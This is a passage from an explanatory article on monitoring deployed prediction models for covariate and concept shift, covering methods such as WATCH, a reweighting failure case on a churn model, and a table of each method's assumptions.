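|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Stays low | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Detects a change | Alarms | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
| Stays low | Alarms | Concept shift |

Reweighting can fail under a severe shift because the calibration data may contain no cases like the new ones. If the hospital model's calibration data includes no patients over 80, reweighting the data from younger patients cannot provide an estimate of how large the model's errors will be on patients over 80.

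Prinster and colleagues illustrated all three cases with simulated sepsis data in which age was the only input, averaging the results over 20 random repetitions. When the population shifted toward young adults, whom the training data covered well, WATCH adapted and raised no alarm. It raised an alarm when the patients were much older than before, and when the risk for children rose but the ages stayed the same. In the latter case, the input martingale correctly remained low. They also report that WATCH outperformed earlier methods on real data.

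The diagnosis is less certain outside a simulation. Both martingales can raise an alarm because a covariate shift and a concept shift happen together, and the input martingale can stay low because it lacks power. The false-alarm guarantee also requires the weights to be correct, but in practice the monitor has to estimate them. Early versions of the paper omitted another assumption from the theory. The researchers have since added it and say the experiments are unaffected.

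Leest and colleagues show how reweighting can go wrong. They used it to estimate the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. When customers really became less active, the estimate was off by only 0.01 on average. When a data fault recorded half of the customers as inactive, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. The fault made active customers look inactive, so the same recorded input now meant a lower risk of cancelling, which is a concept shift for the model even though the customers' behaviour had not changed.

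### What each method needs

| Method | Data from operation | Null hypothesis | Main conditions for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match test with a margin | Inputs | The distance is within the margin | Independent inputs |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Inputs and labels | The average loss is within the tolerance | Independent data, limited loss |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Inputs | The share of large errors is within the tolerance | Mistaken flags are no more common than before |
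| Farid and colleagues | Cost of each trial | The average cost is no higher than in training | Independent trials, limited cost |
| Zheng and colleagues | Inputs | The plan is close to the best one | Known form of the cost function, large samples |
| Prinster and colleagues | Inputs and labels | The weights account for any shift | Correct weights |

A monitor that uses only inputs can still limit false alarms about input changes. But it can't guarantee that an alarm means harm, or that it will detect harm, unless its designers assume a fixed link between inputs and failures. Amoukou and colleagues assume that their error predictor remains reliable enough, and Zheng and colleagues assume that they can compute a plan's cost from the inputs. A concept shift can break either link without changing the inputs.

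When labels arrive late, operators can combine input monitoring with tests of the error rate. After each flight, an airline could compare the landing aid's position estimates with recorded satellite positions and test the error rate within hours. During the approach, the pilot would still have to rely on the input monitor to know whether to trust the current image.
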